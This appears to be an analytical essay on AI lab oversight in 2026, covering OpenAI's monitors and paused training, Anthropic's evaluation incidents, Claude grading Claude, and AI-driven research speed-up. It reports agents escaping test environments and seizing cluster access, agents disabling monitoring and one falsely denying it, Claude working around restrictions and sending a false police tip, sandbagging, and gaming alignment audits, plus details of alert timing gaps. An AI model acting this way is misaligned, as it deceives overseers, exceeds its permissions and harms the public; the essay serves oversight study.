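OpenAI's most serious alerts usually reach its security and training staff within 15 minutes. In September, an AI monitor raised an alert when a model in training reached the live internet. The alert led a person to investigate, and OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment.

OpenAI also replayed the July attack on Hugging Face with its new monitors running. In the original incident, the agents coordinated through a message board they had set up, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. In the replay, the monitors alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their test environment, more than 30 hours before the point of the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI had expanded its monitoring in response to this incident, so the replay shows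 that the system can catch a known attack and is much weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones.

A warning also helps only if someone reads it in time. Because of false alarms, only alerts from the most advanced training runs can page staff at any hour. Alerts from other work wait for working hours, and OpenAI has switched off paging for internal Codex use. The July escape began during an evaluation, so an alert sent at six on a Friday evening could have gone unread until nine on Monday morning. That is 63 hours, twice the advance warning found in the replay. Some critical alerts stop the work automatically, and OpenAI is building a safeguard that would pause it if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

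Agents can also interfere with the alerts. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* describes two cases from early October. A staff member told a GPT-6.1 Sol agent not to send messages about its task, and the agent took this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent that was moving a program to a new system removed the monitoring and falsely told the user that it hadn't. In the first case, the agent seems to have read an instruction too literally. The second is more worrying because the agent misreported what it had done. Both cases left people without a monitor they thought they had, though neither is evidence of a plan to escape oversight. OpenAI is making monitoring harder to disable and is studying whether its agents tend to evade it.

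OpenAI has several times slowed its own work in response to a warning. In July it took a misbehaving internal model offline, although its researchers valued the model and worked more slowly without it. Zvi welcomed the decision but thought it a bad sign that this counted as good news. He also warned that patching each fault as it appears, without finding the common cause, may lead to a larger failure later. In August, OpenAI paused training for Astra for two weeks. It also kept a larger training run on hold while it prepared new safeguards. Zvi quotes a report in which Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said this was because its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

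OpenAI's clearest decision of this kind was to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety work, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that it was more deceptive than earlier models and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI acted on the evidence it had, unlike the fictional committee that votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

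The real decision was also easier because OpenAI gave up one product, while the committee in *AI 2027* had to consider giving up the system that did most of the company's research. OpenAI had a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on sale in November. It did about as well in most alignment evaluations as GPT-6 Astra, which customers already had. Zvi argues that an equal score may mean alignment got worse, since tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI removed the deception it had found in GPT-6.1 Astra or built a model in which the same tests no longer reveal it.

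At Anthropic, a warning came too late. On 9 October 2026, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

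In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to *Fortune*. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller and older models, and recognizing that an AI shouldn't send invented tips to the police doesn't take much ability, so a capability gap is unlikely to explain the delay. It seems more likely that this activity wasn't being monitored closely enough, or that nobody followed up on what was found.

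### Claude as an examiner of Claude

Anthropic also uses its models to examine one another before release. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), quotes an example in which the examiner was the older and smaller model. Anthropic took 1,000 transcripts from tests of Opus 4.6's dangerous abilities and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade them for refusals, deliberate mistakes and other signs of sandbagging. A researcher followed up on the suspicious ones. This saves a lot of reading, but a sample of that size is better for finding common faults than rare ones. If Opus 4.6 had sandbagged in one transcript in a thousand, there would have been a 37 percent chance that the sample contained no examples. Sonnet 4.5 would also have had to recognise deliberate mistakes by a more capable model, which is harder than spotting refusals.

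Anthropic's main alignment test is an automated audit that puts a model through thousands of simulated situations. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 did better in this audit than any earlier model. Anthropic has added longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents to its testing, which it acknowledges still has limits. A model's audit score is also easier to raise than its alignment, as Claude Sonnet 5 showed when it trained an early Opus 4.8 to do well in a similar audit.

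Anthropic has tested whether Claude models favour Claude when grading, by having them rate transcripts with and without being told that Claude had written them. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 favoured Claude by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The smaller Haiku 4.5 showed a clearer bias, which is a mild argument against choosing the smallest model as the trusted examiner. The test can't detect blind spots that the grader shares with the model it grades.

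In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain of its judgment. It kept the rating at "low" three weeks later for Opus 5.5.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives the argument behind these ratings. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, undetected misalignment affecting all their behaviour. If they did, it thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. So the company relies more on its models having acceptable goals than on its monitors stopping a model with unacceptable goals.

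Part of Anthropic's evidence for those goals is its experience with earlier Claude models. Bootstrapping depends on the same inference, that if one generation behaves well, the next can be trusted. This is reasonable while models change gradually, but Anthropic lists as limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report also includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude, which can find gaps in the argument but adds little evidence that Claude can be trusted.

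### How much AI speeds up the next generation

These checks take time, so the speed at which new models arrive matters. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed one unusually good model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment. In an interview published by *The News International* on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

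The two statements are hard to reconcile, but both could be true. If AI lets researchers do 30 percent more work while each improvement takes 30 percent more work than the last, AI contributes a lot but progress doesn't speed up. Kavukcuoglu may also have used a looser definition in an interview than the company used in its report. The October figures are more useful for understanding oversight. They suggest that people were still involved in most of the code that went into new systems, although a person can steer a change without checking it.

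There is a similar disagreement about Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reported that the company's internal measures did not show AI doubling the speed of development over a sustained period. In November METR estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), argues that after this estimate Anthropic could no longer be confident that it was below its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration. METR's figure concerned a more advanced internal model than the one Anthropic was releasing, but Zvi considers the two models reasonably close in ability, and METR's range easily includes a doubling.

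METR's test of Opus 5.5 itself would not have settled whether the model was safe. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten working days under an unpaid agreement, mainly to judge how much it could speed up AI research. METR did not assess the model's alignment, and Anthropic could edit the published summary before METR approved it.

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "high" in AI self-improvement capability, the first model it has released with that rating. The model's system card describes a danger very similar to the one in *AI 2027*. A model could alter evaluation results, produce unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about an experiment, and each act might look like ordinary work. If the model got past automated checks and human review, it could weaken the safety measures OpenAI uses for later models.

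Faster progress leaves less time to find such damage. At the pace Epoch AI measured, 14 points a year, a company that wanted to keep its monitor within 5 points of its newest model would have to approve a new monitor about every 19 weeks. At 1.9 times that pace, it would have about 10 weeks, and a three-week outside test like the one at OpenAI would take up almost a third of them.
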